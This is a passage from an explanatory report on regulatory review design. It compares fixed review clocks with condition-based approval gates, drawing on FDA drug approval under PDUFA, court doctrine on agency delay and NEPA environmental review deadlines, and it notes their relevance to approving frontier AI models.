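# Fixed review clocks versus condition-based gates for approving powerful technologies

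## What review clocks and approval gates are

Governments require the makers of some products, such as new drugs, aircraft and nuclear reactors, to get permission before selling or operating them. Large mergers and federal construction projects go through similar reviews. A review clock sets in advance the maximum or minimum time a review can take. A condition-based gate has no set date and holds a product back until someone has shown that it meets stated conditions. Lawmakers and AI companies now face a choice between the two for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time.

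Suppose a company has built a home battery for storing solar power, and regulators worry that it could catch fire. Under a fixed review clock, a safety agency must decide within 30 days of the application. Under a condition-based gate, the company may not sell the battery until it has passed a stated set of fire tests. If the agency's laboratory breaks down in the second week, the clock still requires a decision by day 30, with whatever evidence the agency has. The gate keeps the battery off the market until the laboratory is running again and the battery has passed, however long that takes.

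### The five parts of a review design

The 30-day rule for the battery doesn't specify when the 30 days begin or what the company may do on day 31 if it has heard nothing. The length of the review is only one of the five parts of a complete design.

A review clock usually starts when an application is filed, but it can also start when the reviewer accepts the file as complete. The difference matters because the applicant controls the filing date and the reviewer controls the acceptance date.

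The rules must also state who has to show what. The agency may have to prove that the battery is dangerous before it can stop the sale, or the company may have to prove that it is safe. If there is too little evidence to prove either, the battery goes on sale under the first rule and stays off the market under the second.

A time limit can bind either the reviewer or the applicant. A ceiling clock sets a deadline for the reviewer, so the applicant does not face an open-ended wait. A floor clock, also called a waiting period, sets how long the applicant must wait before going ahead, which guarantees the reviewer a chance to examine the product while it can still be stopped. A single period can serve both purposes, as the waiting period for large US mergers does.

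Review clocks also differ in their default at expiry, which is what happens if time runs out with no decision. The product may go ahead, it may stay blocked as if the reviewer had refused, or the application may remain pending with no legal consequence. If the US merger authorities do not act in time, the deal can close, whereas a drug remains unapproved if the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) misses its target date. Two reviews with the same number of days can therefore put the reviewer in very different positions.

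Congress has written defaults in both directions. Wu (2025), in *Statutory Deadlines for Agency Regulation*, describes "hammer" provisions, which attach an automatic consequence to an agency's lateness. In 1984 Congress banned the land disposal of certain hazardous wastes unless the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) found within 32 months that the ban was unnecessary. In 1990 it gave the FDA 24 months to finish its rules on food labels, after which the agency's own draft would become binding. The default also determines who will press the agency to hurry, since a company wants the EPA to finish if its disposal method is about to become illegal, but not if it profits from the agency's silence. Gavoor and Platt (2025) point out in *Agency Delay and the Courts* that an agency racing to avoid a hammer may cut short its deliberation and public comment, and neglect its other work.

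Finally, the rules may let someone extend the time limit or stop the clock, which means suspending it, usually while the applicant supplies missing information. Without this power, reviewers must sometimes decide on an incomplete file, even when the applicant is responsible for the missing information, but if they can use it at will, the time limit doesn't constrain them.

### The two errors

A reviewer can approve something harmful or hold back something useful. Delay is a partial form of the second error, since buyers of a good battery that arrives a year late lose a year of use. No time limit removes both errors. In principle, another week of testing is worthwhile when the chance of finding a serious defect that week, multiplied by the harm the defect would do, exceeds the value of a week's use of the product. A fixed clock sets the same stopping point for every product, while a gate lets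 it vary with the evidence. How much the gate helps depends on how well its required tests measure the danger.

Delay is by far the more visible of the two errors, because an applicant can count the days. In their *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, Tutt, Callahan and colleagues (2026) asked the US Supreme Court to make it easier to sue over agency delay. Their client, Baoming Chen, sent the US immigration service a nine-page waiver application in April 2021 and had no answer when he sued nearly two years later. They also list stalled construction, idle disaster funds and hospitals waiting for approvals. This is an advocate's brief and gives only the applicant's side, but it includes a named person, a filing date and a harm that grows by the day, as complaints about delay usually do.

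Nobody can write an equivalent document for averted harm. When the agency keeps a battery that would have caught fire off the market, the household that would have bought it doesn't know it avoided a fire.

Reviewers sometimes face pressure to be cautious as well. Customers who would have gained from a product that never appeared are just as hard to find, and after a disaster people can readily identify the official who signed the approval. A reviewer is likely to hear from the applicant during the review, and from the public once something has gone wrong.

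### When a US agency misses its deadline

Delay is common enough that US courts have a body of law on it. Gersen and O'Connell (2008), in *Deadlines in Administrative Law*, assembled data on federal rulemaking and called deadlines "extremely common" in the modern administrative state. But by their figures, as reported by Wu, only about 8% of rulemakings had a deadline set by statute, though these tended to be the more important ones. Agencies finished an average of 386 days after the deadline, and 508 days after it for rules classed as significant. The deadlines still sped up rulemaking by around 100 days. *Regulation deadlines created by Congress are meaningless, report says*, from the think tank R Street, gives a broader count. It found 2,684 deadlines with specific dates in 20 years of legislation, of which agencies had missed about 1,400.

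These numbers mostly describe rules that agencies write for whole industries. Product reviews may not run as late, because a company waiting for a decision on its own product will probably push harder than the scattered beneficiaries of a rule.

The leading case on the legal effect of a missed deadline is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Brock v. Pierce County* (1986). Congress had provided that the Secretary of Labor "shall" rule on suspected misuse of job-training grants within 120 days of receiving a "complaint". Auditors reported on Pierce County, in Washington State, in September 1978, and the department did not rule until February 1981. The start of the 120 days was itself disputed, because the department maintained that its own audit was not a complaint. The county argued that the department had lost its power to recover the money.

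All the justices disagreed. They reasoned that Congress had named no consequence for lateness, and that courts should not assume an agency loses its power to act when a milder remedy exists. The milder remedy was a lawsuit under the Administrative Procedure Act, the general statute on how federal agencies operate, which lets a court "compel agency action unlawfully withheld or unreasonably delayed". The Court left open that some other deadline might bar late action even if the statute did not expressly say so. But an agency usually keeps its power to act after a deadline passes, so a missed deadline does not count as approval unless Congress has provided that it does.

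How readily a court will order an agency to act is a separate matter, and here the main authority is the D.C. Circuit's *Telecommunications Research and Action Center v. FCC* (1984), known as TRAC. Consumer groups had asked the Federal Communications Commission in July 1979 whether the telephone company AT&T owed its customers refunds. Five years later they had no decision, only a series of forecasts that one was near. The judges drew six considerations out of earlier cases:

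1. A "rule of reason" governs how long an agency may take.
2. Any timetable from Congress can give that rule its content.
3. Delay is less tolerable where human health and welfare are at stake than in economic regulation.
4. Courts should weigh what other work the agency would have to put aside.
5. They should also weigh the interests that the delay harms.
6. They need not find bad faith in order to find the delay unreasonable.

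The court set out the test but did not apply it. The Commission had by then promised dates for its decisions, and the judges kept the case open to make sure it met them.

That outcome is fairly typical. According to Gavoor and Platt, most federal appeals courts use the TRAC factors or something close to them, and so treat a missed statutory deadline as one consideration among several. The Fourth and Tenth Circuits hold that a judge must order the agency to act once a mandatory deadline has passed, a position Wu regards as an outlier. Gavoor and Platt collected 103 published appellate opinions on delay claims from 1992 to 2022 and found that the plaintiff usually lost. Their sample leaves out settlements and cases in which the agency acted before the judges could rule, so suing is probably more useful than these results suggest. A plaintiff who wins gets an order that the agency decide, often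 with a timetable, but never an order that it decide in the plaintiff's favour.

A court order to act may also achieve little if the agency lacks money. *Self-Imposed Agency Deadlines* (Mastrodimos, 2023) describes this problem at Yucca Mountain, the planned national store for nuclear waste. Congress gave the Nuclear Regulatory Commission three years to process the Department of Energy's licence application, which arrived in 2008, and then repeatedly failed to fund the work. By 2012 the department had about $25 million left and expected to need $14 million a month. The deadline passed, but this did not automatically license the site. In 2013 the D.C. Circuit ordered the Commission to resume work with the $11.1 million that remained. Brett Kavanaugh, then a judge on that court, wrote that agencies could not be free to disregard a law in this way, while the dissenting judge, Merrick Garland,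 thought the court was ordering "a useless thing". Gavoor and Platt generally favour enforcement because courts can at least compel agencies to act, though at Yucca Mountain the Commission had little money left to do so.

### Gates with dates, clocks that end in refusal

A review can combine a clock with a gate, as the Yucca Mountain review did. The department had to show that its site met the conditions for a licence, and the Commission had three years to judge whether it did. The battery agency could likewise require the fire tests, forbid sales for 30 days after the results arrive, and commit to answering by day 60, with no answer counting as refusal. The plain 30-day rule can also end in refusal, if the company has to prove safety and has not done so by day 30. The designs differ most when the deadline arrives before the evidence does, because the regulator then has to relax either the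 deadline or the condition.

Two questions show whether the review clock or the approval condition gives way in a particular system. What happens when the reviewer runs short of time, and what can each side do to change the clock or the condition? These questions apply to drugs and mergers as well as to AI models.

A reviewer short of time can approve on thin evidence, reject the application to be safe, ask for an extension, miss the date, or take staff off other work. Gersen and O'Connell argue that deadlines pull resources away from work that has none, and they warn of poorer decisions. They also found that deadlines are associated with "interim final" rules, which take effect before the public can comment. They reported that some courts scrutinise hurried decisions less closely, but Wu later searched federal appellate decisions up to March 2024 and found only two that even suggested this.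 If Wu is right, an American agency that rushes is unlikely to get more lenient review, and it may prefer missing a deadline to being overturned.

Applicants and reviewers can both affect the timing of a review. An applicant can file before the evidence is ready, deliver the most important data near the end, withdraw and start again, or sue. The reviewer can declare the file incomplete, ask a question that stops the clock, or time its decision to suit itself. Chen's first suit failed, and he filed notice of appeal on a Friday in August 2024. The immigration service approved his application the following Monday. The appeals court dismissed the case as moot, without deciding whether a wait of more than three years had been lawful.

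With a gate, companies and agencies can influence the decision by changing the condition or how it is tested. The battery company can lobby for easier fire tests, choose which units it sends to the laboratory, or argue that a near miss should count as a pass. An agency that dislikes the product can add another test. Both have much more room to do this when the condition is "shown to be safe" than when it specifies a temperature, a number of cells and a laboratory that the company does not pay.

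## Drug approval at the FDA: a target date without automatic approval

Under the FDA's condition-based gate, a company may not sell a new medicine in the United States until it has supplied evidence that the medicine is safe and effective and the agency has approved it. Since 1992 the FDA has also had a review clock, which sets a target date for each decision. The agency usually meets that date, but a drug is not approved automatically if the date passes. The FDA has decided on hundreds of drugs under this system, enough for researchers to measure how its decisions change as a deadline approaches.

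### The 1992 bargain

From the 1970s to the 1990s, critics of the FDA complained more about slow approvals than about rejected drugs, according to *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012). Since 1962 the drug statute has required a decision within 180 days of filing, unless the applicant agrees to more time, but the agency faced few consequences for missing this deadline. In 1992 the average review took more than 29 months, according to *U.S. Chamber Comments on FDA's PDUFA VIII Reauthorization Process* (2026), a letter from the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the main American business lobby.

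Under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992 (PDUFA), drug companies pay fees that the FDA spends on reviewing drugs, and in exchange the agency commits to act on most applications by a target date. By law, the fees add to the agency's ordinary budget and cannot replace it. The FDA's drug centre grew from 1,041 employees in 1981 to 2,395 in 2005.

The FDA negotiates the target dates with the industry every five years and sets them out in a commitment letter; they are not in the Act. The current letter, *PDUFA Reauthorization Performance Goals and Procedures Fiscal Years 2023 Through 2027*, commits the agency to "review and act on" 90% of standard applications within 10 months and 90% of priority applications within 6. Priority review is for drugs that would significantly improve on existing treatments, or that treat a condition with no satisfactory alternative. If the active ingredient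 is new, the count begins only after a 60-day filing step, so the periods are about 12 and 8 months from the day the application arrives. Those are also the current median approval times, according to the Chamber.

Under the 90% goal, the FDA can be late on one application in ten and still keep its promise. KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress* noted in 2008 that no law requires the agency to meet the target date for any particular drug. The pressure to meet this ceiling clock comes from the fees, which Congress must re-enact every five years. Carpenter and colleagues argue that an agency with a poor record would risk losing tens of millions of dollars that pay its staff.

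### One application from filing to decision

Suppose a company has finished its trials of a new blood-pressure drug and plans to apply on 1 January. At least two months earlier, it should meet the reviewers and agree on what a complete application contains. The reviewers may let the company send a few minor pieces, such as updated data on how long the pills keep, up to 30 days after it applies. The full report of a main clinical trial must be in the application from the start.

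The FDA then has 60 days, until 2 March, to decide whether the file is complete enough to review. If it isn't, the agency refuses to file it, and the company has to fix it and start again. A company that disagrees can insist on a review, which the FDA calls filing "over protest", but it then loses the scheduled progress meetings. The reviewers also generally won't look at new material, and if they turn the drug down, a later attempt has no target date.

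If the FDA accepts the file, the target date for a standard review is 2 January of the following year. By mid-March the company receives a letter with the reviewers' first concerns and their planned timetable. Around the middle of the review the team holds an internal meeting, and within about two weeks a project manager phones the company about significant problems, safety concerns and any studies it may have to run after approval. A late-cycle meeting follows, usually at least three months before the target date. If the agency wants advice from outside experts, it aims to convene a committee of them at least two months before the target date. The last weeks are crowded because the team has to weigh the committee's advice, settle the label and reach a decision.

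In November the company sends in a major new analysis of its main trial. The FDA may treat this as a "major amendment" and move the target date by three months, to 2 April. It can do so only once in each round of review and, except in rare cases, only when the new material could lead to approval in that round. It can also add three months if it discovers that the company's list left out a factory it needs to inspect.

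The round ends with an approval or a complete response letter, in which the FDA declines to approve the drug in its present form and lists what is wrong. The company can correct the problems and resubmit, which starts a new clock of two months for small corrections or six months for larger ones. According to preliminary figures in the FDA's *Performance Report to Congress* for fiscal 2025, 76% of priority applications and 68% of standard applications filed in the year to September 2024 received approval in the first round.

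### What a missed date does

If the FDA has not decided by 2 April, the blood-pressure drug stays off the market and the application stays pending. The FDA counts the application as overdue in its annual report.

Under the 1938 drug statute, an application took effect automatically after 60 days unless the FDA objected or postponed it. In September 1960 the William S. Merrell Company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. The reviewer, Frances Kelsey, doubted the safety data but could not prove that the drug was dangerous. She told the company that its application was incomplete, which restarted the clock, and did so again each time Merrell resubmitted. By late 1961 doctors had linked thalidomide to severe birth defects in thousands of babies abroad, and Merrell withdrew the application in March 1962. Congress abolished automatic approval later that year. Kelsey's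 care is usually credited for keeping the drug off the market, but she also relied on her power to restart the clock, because the application would otherwise have taken effect automatically.

Under the present rules, a reviewer with Kelsey's doubts can let the date pass, though this happens fairly rarely. Of the new drug applications filed in the year to September 2024, the FDA acted on time on 38 of 40 priority applications and 27 of the 29 standard ones that had come due. But an "action" includes a complete response letter, which declines to approve the drug, and even the company's withdrawal of its application. The on-time rate therefore measures how fast the FDA finishes a round of review, not how often it approves drugs.

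A company still has good reason to fear a missed date. A late application can no longer help the agency meet its annual goal, and Carpenter and colleagues point out that reviewers therefore have much less reason to hurry.

### The other clock: 30 days before a human trial

The FDA uses an automatic default at an earlier stage, when a company first wants to test an experimental drug in people. The company sends the agency its laboratory and animal test results, manufacturing details and a trial plan. The trial may begin 30 days after the FDA receives these unless the agency imposes a "clinical hold". The 30 days are a minimum wait for the company and, in practice, a deadline for the reviewer, because the trial can go ahead if the FDA does nothing.

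There is a reasonable case for the difference. An early trial usually exposes a few dozen people who have given their consent. An independent ethics board must approve the trial, and the FDA can halt it at any later point. A marketed drug can reach millions of people before anyone notices a rare side effect.

The FDA can also object easily. A reviewer can impose a hold by telephone if the company has supplied too little information to judge the risk, without showing that the drug is dangerous. A hold reverses the default, so the trial can't start or resume until the FDA allows it. The agency aims to answer 90% of companies' replies to a hold within 30 days, but the trial stays on hold if the answer is late. The FDA thus has two nearly opposite rules for what happens when it doesn't respond, and the popular phrase "FDA for AI" could refer to either.

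### Bunching before the target date

Carpenter and colleagues studied 1,034 drugs with new active ingredients that the FDA approved between 1950 and 2008. For each month of review, they estimated the chance that the FDA would approve a still-pending drug that month. If deadlines had no effect, that chance should not jump in any particular month.

Priority drugs submitted under PDUFA had a six-month target date, and their chance of approval was about eight times higher in the sixth month than in the fourth. It then fell nearly twelvefold by the eighth month. Before PDUFA, approvals were unusually rare in the sixth month.

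Standard drugs allow a better test because their deadline changed. From 1993 to 1997 it was 12 months, and approvals peaked in month 12. The agency then switched to 10 months, and the peak moved to month 10. The later peak was less sharp, with about twice as many approvals in month 10 as in month 11, a difference small enough to be chance. Still, it is hard to think of a property of the drugs that would have moved the peak by two months at that time. The target date's effect on when the FDA approves drugs is among the best-established findings in this literature.

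### Are the last-minute approvals worse?

Whether the date also makes the decisions worse is much more contested. Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn first reported that it might in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems*, published in the New England Journal of Medicine in March 2008. They compared drugs approved in the two months before their deadline with drugs approved at other times, using odds ratios. A ratio of 1 means both groups had the same odds of a problem, and 2 means the odds were twice as high for drugs approved just before the deadline. The ratio was 5.5 for withdrawal from the market on safety grounds, 4.4 for a later black-box warning, the most serious kind on a drug's label, and 3.3 for the manufacturer discontinuing a dosage form. The estimates were imprecise, with a 95% interval for withdrawals of 1.3 to 27.8.

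The FDA objected at once that its officials could not reproduce the numbers from their own records, according to Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed*. Three of them, Nardinelli, Lanthier and Temple, set out their objections in a letter to the journal. Douglas Throckmorton, a deputy director of the FDA's drug centre, added that the agency approved the vast majority of new drugs at or just before the deadline anyway. Carpenter then admitted some errors but maintained that the FDA's records had errors too, according to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*.

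The corrected figures appeared that July. Of 88 drugs approved close to the deadline, 15% later had a black-box warning or a safety withdrawal, compared with 5% of 226 others. The first version had given 14% and 3%, as Fierce Pharma's *Study reaffirms safety flags for last-minute meds* noted. The correction lowered the implied odds ratio from about 5 to a little over 3. The corrected percentages represent only about 13 drugs in one group and 11 in the other, so reclassifying three or four drugs would change the result substantially. If 88 of 314 drugs fell in the window, Carpenter and Throckmorton were presumably counting different things, perhaps different review rounds or extended dates.

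In a 2012 article, Carpenter and colleagues analyzed 337 drugs approved from 1993 to 2007, adjusting for the disease, the year, priority status, the company's earlier approvals and the number of existing drugs for the same condition. Drugs approved within two months of the deadline had an odds ratio of 3.27 for a new black-box warning and 6.92 for a safety withdrawal. They also had significantly more safety alerts, but the difference in discontinued dosage forms was no longer statistically significant. The published standard errors imply 95% intervals of roughly 1.2 to 8.7 for warnings and 1.5 to 32 for withdrawals, so the direction of the difference is fairly secure in these data but its size is uncertain.

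Carpenter and colleagues suspect that the damage happens in the crowded final weeks. In a 2003 survey, FDA staff told inspectors from the Department of Health and Human Services about a "rush to finalize drug labels at the end of the process". A hurried label might omit a dangerous interaction or recommend too high a dose. Carpenter and colleagues also found that drugs reviewed under deadlines were less likely to go before an advisory committee than earlier drugs. It is less clear whether this was especially true of drugs approved just before the deadline, since only one of their two models showed a significant difference.

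### Hard cases or hurried ones

The main weakness of all this work is that drugs are not randomly assigned approval dates. Reviewers may approve a straightforward drug with time to spare but debate an ambiguous safety signal until the last week. Drugs approved at the deadline would then have had more problems after approval even with another six months of review. Carpenter and colleagues tried to address this by matching each deadline drug with similar drugs approved at other times, but they could match only on characteristics they could measure. They acknowledge that nothing can fully remove the problem in a study of this kind.

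Difficulty probably isn't the whole explanation, though. The comparison group includes drugs the FDA approved either before the final two months or after the deadline, and the late ones should include some of the hardest cases. If difficulty alone caused the later problems, those drugs should worsen the comparison group's record.

A black-box warning added after approval might mean that reviewers missed something and patients suffered, or equally that the FDA approved a useful drug and improved its label when more data came in. Carpenter and colleagues did find that each safety withdrawal was associated with about 30,000 additional reports of deaths among people taking the drug. They treat such numbers as only suggestive, because the reports record a doctor's or a manufacturer's suspicion and many cases go unreported.

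Others besides FDA staff have doubted the finding. Cohen, Gurun and Li, who largely agree with it, cite a 2017 analysis by Schick and colleagues as a challenge to its robustness. Last-minute approvals probably carry somewhat more risk, but the best-known ratios, of five or more, seem too uncertain to base a policy on.

### December and the end of the month

A target date can fall on any day of the year, so PDUFA cannot explain why drug approvals surge every December. Cohen, Gurun and Li (2021) documented this surge in the United States, the European Union, Japan, China and South Korea in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*. Of the 3,312 American approvals they studied from 1980 to 2016, 15% came in December, compared with about 8% if approvals were spread evenly. Outside the United States, December's share was 21%. Approvals also rose in the last ten days of each month,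 in the week before Thanksgiving in the United States, and before the Lunar New Year in the Asian countries but not in the West.

Cohen and colleagues call the December surge in drug approvals "desk-clearing". The FDA reports its output by a fiscal year that ends in September, so a formal quota would produce a rush in September, not December. The surge was larger when the agency had approved few drugs earlier in the year. Drugs approved in these surges had more reports of side effects, including deaths, and the difference was greater for drugs approved in the busiest Decembers.

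This is a somewhat cleaner test than the PDUFA comparison because the calendar has little to do with how difficult a drug is to review. The researchers found that drugs approved in December were no more novel than others and took no longer to review. They also looked for signs that companies timed their applications to come due in a lax month. A standard application would have to arrive in February to come due in December, and a priority one in June, but filings did not surge in either month. The measure of harm is weaker than the measure of timing. Popular drugs generate more reports of harm because more people take them, and the researchers could adjust for use directly only in the United States. They also couldn't see when agencies rejected drugs.

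They roughly estimate that hurried reviews cause between 1,400 and 9,000 deaths a year. They add that the overall effect on patients is unclear, because hurrying might do some good if the agency is normally too cautious. Even then, they argue, it would make no sense to relax the standard only for drugs that happen to come up in December. They suggest spreading approvals more evenly, or using a "holding tank" in which some drugs approved in busy periods get a second look before the final go-ahead. Reviewers without a deadline will apparently set their own, so abolishing the target date would not stop approvals from bunching.

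### The gains from speed

None of these studies compares the losses with what patients gained from getting drugs earlier. Philipson, Berndt, Gottschalk and Sun attempted that comparison in *Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA* (2008). An earlier version, *Assessing the Safety and Efficacy of the FDA* (Philipson, Berndt and colleagues, 2005), estimated that patients gained 180,000 to 310,000 life-years from faster access under PDUFA. It also estimated the harm from drugs that companies submitted in PDUFA's first two five-year periods and that later left the market for safety reasons. That loss was at most about 56,000 life-years, even if PDUFA caused all of it.

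By that count the gains were at least three times the losses, but the two figures rest on different kinds of evidence. The gains come from an estimate of the economic value of earlier sales, which the researchers converted into life-years without observing whether patients lived longer. The losses depend heavily on how many heart attacks one attributes to a single drug, the painkiller Vioxx, which Merck withdrew in 2004.

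The estimate also combines the effects of PDUFA's funding and its target dates. More reviewers would have shortened reviews to some extent without any target, so the study supports paying for faster review more clearly than it supports a fixed deadline. It is also compatible with Carpenter's results, because a system can help patients on average even if the decisions it makes in the last few weeks before a deadline are worse than the rest.

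### How companies and reviewers use the rules

A company gains time if it can start the clock before its evidence is ready. The 60-day filing step exists partly to prevent this, and the poor terms for filing over protest discourage companies from submitting incomplete applications.

Late amendments are harder to police. A company that learns in the tenth month that reviewers have a serious doubt can send a major new analysis and hope for an extension. Three more months of review are much better for the company than a complete response letter, after which it must correct the problem, resubmit and often wait another six months. The reviewers may welcome the extension too. Each round allows only one extension, so the delay cannot go on indefinitely, but the rules do not distinguish a company that has just finished an analysis from one that has been holding it back.

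The simplest way for a reviewer to meet the target date without taking a risk is to refuse approval. A complete response letter counts as an on-time action and leaves the company to do the remaining work. Carpenter and colleagues say that a rejection just before the deadline also endangers the FDA's reputation much less than an approval does. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce complains that the agency sends too many of these letters for drugs it ends up approving, particularly over factory problems, even when the clinical data are strong.

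The Chamber represents the companies, and its argument has a gap. Later approval doesn't show that the first refusal was unnecessary, because the company may have repaired the factory in between. The research can't settle the matter either, because Carpenter's and Cohen's samples contain only approved drugs and so can't show whether refusals cluster before the target date as approvals do. The FDA began publishing its complete response letters in 2025, which should make that test possible.

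If refusals do cluster near deadlines, the studies of later safety problems have missed another effect of deadlines. Some useful drugs would have arrived a year late because a reviewer ran out of time and refused them as the safer choice.

### Staff cuts, vouchers and the 2027 renewal

In March 2025 the Department of Health and Human Services announced that it would cut about 3,500 jobs at the FDA. It promised to spare drug reviewers, but reviews also depend on the people who arrange inspections and meetings. That June KalVista Pharmaceuticals, which had applied to sell a pill for a rare swelling disorder, disclosed that the FDA would miss its target date of 17 June because of a heavy workload and limited resources. The FDA approved the pill in early July, a few weeks late. Under the 1938 rule, KalVista could have begun selling it on the day the review clock ran out.

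By the end of September 2025, the FDA was meeting 8 of its 10 review goals for applications received in the previous twelve months. It had made one late decision in each of the other two categories, which involved very few applications. But it had decided only 4 of that year's 30 standard applications for new drugs, so it was too early to tell from these figures whether the cuts would slow the longer reviews due in 2026.

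In June 2025, while its staff was shrinking, the FDA announced national priority vouchers for products that serve what it considers national health priorities. A voucher holder can expect a decision in one to two months instead of ten to twelve. The FDA named the first nine recipients that October. To meet the shorter timeline, it asks companies to send the manufacturing section and a draft label at least 60 days before the rest of the application, so part of the review happens before the clock starts. It also reserves the right to take longer if the data are insufficient or ambiguous, or if the review is unusually complex.

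No published study of FDA deadlines covers reviews this short. The early draft label is a sensible precaution, since rushed labels are suspected of causing some of the later safety problems. Outside advisers are harder to fit in, because an ordinary priority review allows for a committee meeting at least six weeks before the target date, and six weeks is most of a voucher review.

The fee programme is due for renewal because the FDA's authority to collect fees expires in September 2027. The FDA and the industry finished their technical talks in May 2026, according to the American Action Forum's *Weekly Checkup*, and the agency published the proposed terms for 2028 to 2032 in August. MichBio's *PDUFA VIII* reports that these terms keep the existing review periods, which the industry group welcomed.

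The proposed changes mostly concern what happens around the target date. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Releases Proposed PDUFA VIII Commitment Letter* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes a new one-time, three-month extension. If inspectors find faults at a factory, the company could meet with the FDA to discuss its repairs, and the FDA could then move the target date instead of sending a refusal. Companies could also ask to discuss their factories with the FDA three to six months before they apply.

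The industry has thus bargained for a longer wait in some cases, which makes sense because the FDA won't approve a drug until a factory is fit to make it. If the deadline arrives first and can't be extended, the FDA refuses the application and a second round of review follows. The same terms provide for outside assessors to study first-round reviews from fiscal 2028. They would examine when and why the FDA refused applications or extended its target dates, and look for refusals that it could have avoided.

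Congress still has to pass the user fee renewal. In November 2026, a senior FDA official expected the midterm elections to have no effect on it, according to *FDA official expects user fee reauthorization despite midterm shakeup*, published by RAPS, a professional society for regulatory staff. If the fees lapsed, companies would still have to prove that their drugs were safe and effective, but the FDA would have less money to pay the reviewers who assess the evidence.

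## Environmental impact statements: deadlines enforced in court

A drug company has to show the FDA that its product is safe and effective. The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) sets no such standard for projects. A federal agency that wants to approve a mine or pay for a highway must first study the environmental damage and compare the alternatives, but it may then choose the most harmful one.

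President Nixon signed the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) on 1 January 1970. The act requires a "detailed statement" for every major federal action that significantly affects the environment, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA)*. Agencies call this an environmental impact statement. In *Strycker's Bay Neighborhood Council v. Karlen* (1980), the Supreme Court held that an agency has no duty to favour the environment in the decision that follows. NEPA is therefore a condition-based gate that an agency passes by completing an adequate study, whatever the study finds.

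Congress originally set no time limit for the study and gave no agency the power to enforce the requirement, so opponents of projects enforced it by suing. The Administrative Conference of the United States' *National Environmental Policy Act* explains that when an agency lost, the court would stop the project until the agency had complied. A judge could halt a highway for an inadequate chapter on wetlands, but not for destroying them.

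Most federal decisions need much less than a full statement. If an agency expects no significant effects, or doesn't know whether there will be any, it can write a shorter environmental assessment. It can also exempt routine categories of work. These two routes cover about 99% of reviews, according to the Council on Environmental Quality's *Environmental Impact Statement Timelines (2010-2024)* (2025). The argument over delay mostly concerns the remaining 1%, which includes many of the largest mines, pipelines and power lines.

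### How long the statements took

The Council, a White House office that oversees NEPA, timed 1,903 statements that agencies finished between 2010 and 2024. The median time from the notice of intent, which publicly announces the study, to the final statement was 3.2 years for 2010 to 2018 and then fell.

| Year of final statement | Median time | Finished within two years |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 3.6 years | 24% |
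| 2020 | 3.0 years | 30% |
| 2021 | 2.5 years | 39% |
| 2022 | 2.8 years | 41% |
| 2023 | 2.5 years | 33% |
| 2024 | 2.2 years | 41% |

The deadlines Congress introduced in June 2023 can't explain the drop between 2019 and 2021. President Trump had set a two-year goal for major infrastructure projects in 2017, and the Council wrote a two-year limit into its regulations in 2020. In January 2025, the Council cautioned that the statutory deadline was too new to show up in its data. Its yearly figures also leave out reviews still under way, which are likely to include some of the slowest. A better test would follow every statement begun in a given year until it was finished.

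A few very long reviews skew the averages upward. Fifteen statements took between 13 and 14 years, while 542 took two years or less. The White House puts the average review of an energy project at 4.5 years, according to Joule Post's *BAAJA Permitting Reform Becomes Law and Cuts NEPA Lawsuits to 150 Days* (2026). The Council's average for all statements from 2010 to 2018, measured to the agency's decision, was also 4.5 years. The median on the same measure for 2021 to 2024 was 2.5 years.

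### The deadlines of 2023

An agency now has one year to finish an environmental assessment and two years to finish an environmental impact statement. Under the U.S. Code, the clock starts when the agency decides that NEPA requires the document, tells the applicant that a right-of-way application is complete, or publishes a notice of intent, whichever comes first.

Suppose a developer wants to build a solar farm on federal land. The agency confirms on 1 March 2024 that the right-of-way application is complete, but does not publish its notice of intent until 1 September. The statement is due on 1 March 2026, two years after the earlier of these events. The developer cannot start the clock by filing an application, as a drug company can, because all three events that can start it are steps the agency takes.

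An agency that can't finish in time may set a new deadline, with only as much extra time as the work needs. It must consult the applicant but does not need the applicant's consent. If the agency misses the deadline, the applicant can go to court. A judge who finds the agency late must set a schedule for it to act within 90 days, unless it needs longer to comply with the law. This is a stronger remedy than late agencies usually face under the TRAC test.

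Even so, the judge can only order the agency to finish the document. A project isn't approved just because its study is late, and the agency may still refuse permission when the study is done. The ceiling clock also stops at the final statement, so NEPA sets no deadline for the decision itself. In the Council's data, the decision came a median of 2.8 months and an average of 5.3 months after the final statement. The Council's regulations had long set a floor clock of 30 days between the final statement and the decision, but no maximum.

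Developers also have a reason not to sue. If a company wins, the agency may finish the document in 90 days under court order, and the project's opponents can then challenge it as inadequate. Congress applies milder pressure by requiring each agency to report every missed deadline once a year, with an explanation and the name of the responsible office.

### Ways round the clock

An agency can do much of the study before the official start. It can survey wildlife, model traffic and meet local governments for a year, then publish its notice of intent with half the work finished. The Council's 2020 regulations expressly allowed work before the notice. Since the official figures also count from the notice, some of the recent improvement may come from agencies doing more of the work before it, though nobody has measured how much.

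The clock starts at the earliest of the three events, presumably to limit this, but an agency can postpone all of them. It can ask the applicant for more data before calling the application complete, much as Frances Kelsey did with thalidomide, and put off deciding whether NEPA requires a statement. A developer may not mind, because early fieldwork tends to produce a study that is harder to challenge. But nobody outside the project can see how long the review really takes.

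Work on a statement could also stop because the developer ran out of money, the plans changed or another agency was late. Agencies did not consistently announce these pauses, so the Council counted idle months as review time. The 2023 amendments do not let agencies stop the clock, so an agency that pauses must now extend the deadline to a specific date, which should at least make pauses easier to see.

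Congress also limited the length of the documents to 75 pages for an assessment and 150 for a full statement, or 300 if the project is extraordinarily complex, not counting citations and appendices. The R Street Institute (2021) put the median statement at 490 pages in 2016 and 312 in 2019, so agencies would have to cut a typical statement by at least half or move material to the appendices. Moving the material would save them little work.

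Some provisions do reduce the work. An agency need not commission new research unless the research is essential to choosing among the alternatives and its cost and duration are reasonable. The developer may also draft the statement under the agency's supervision, which saves staff time but lets the party that most wants approval write the first draft. The agency must evaluate the draft independently and take responsibility for it.

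### One railway, from notice to Supreme Court

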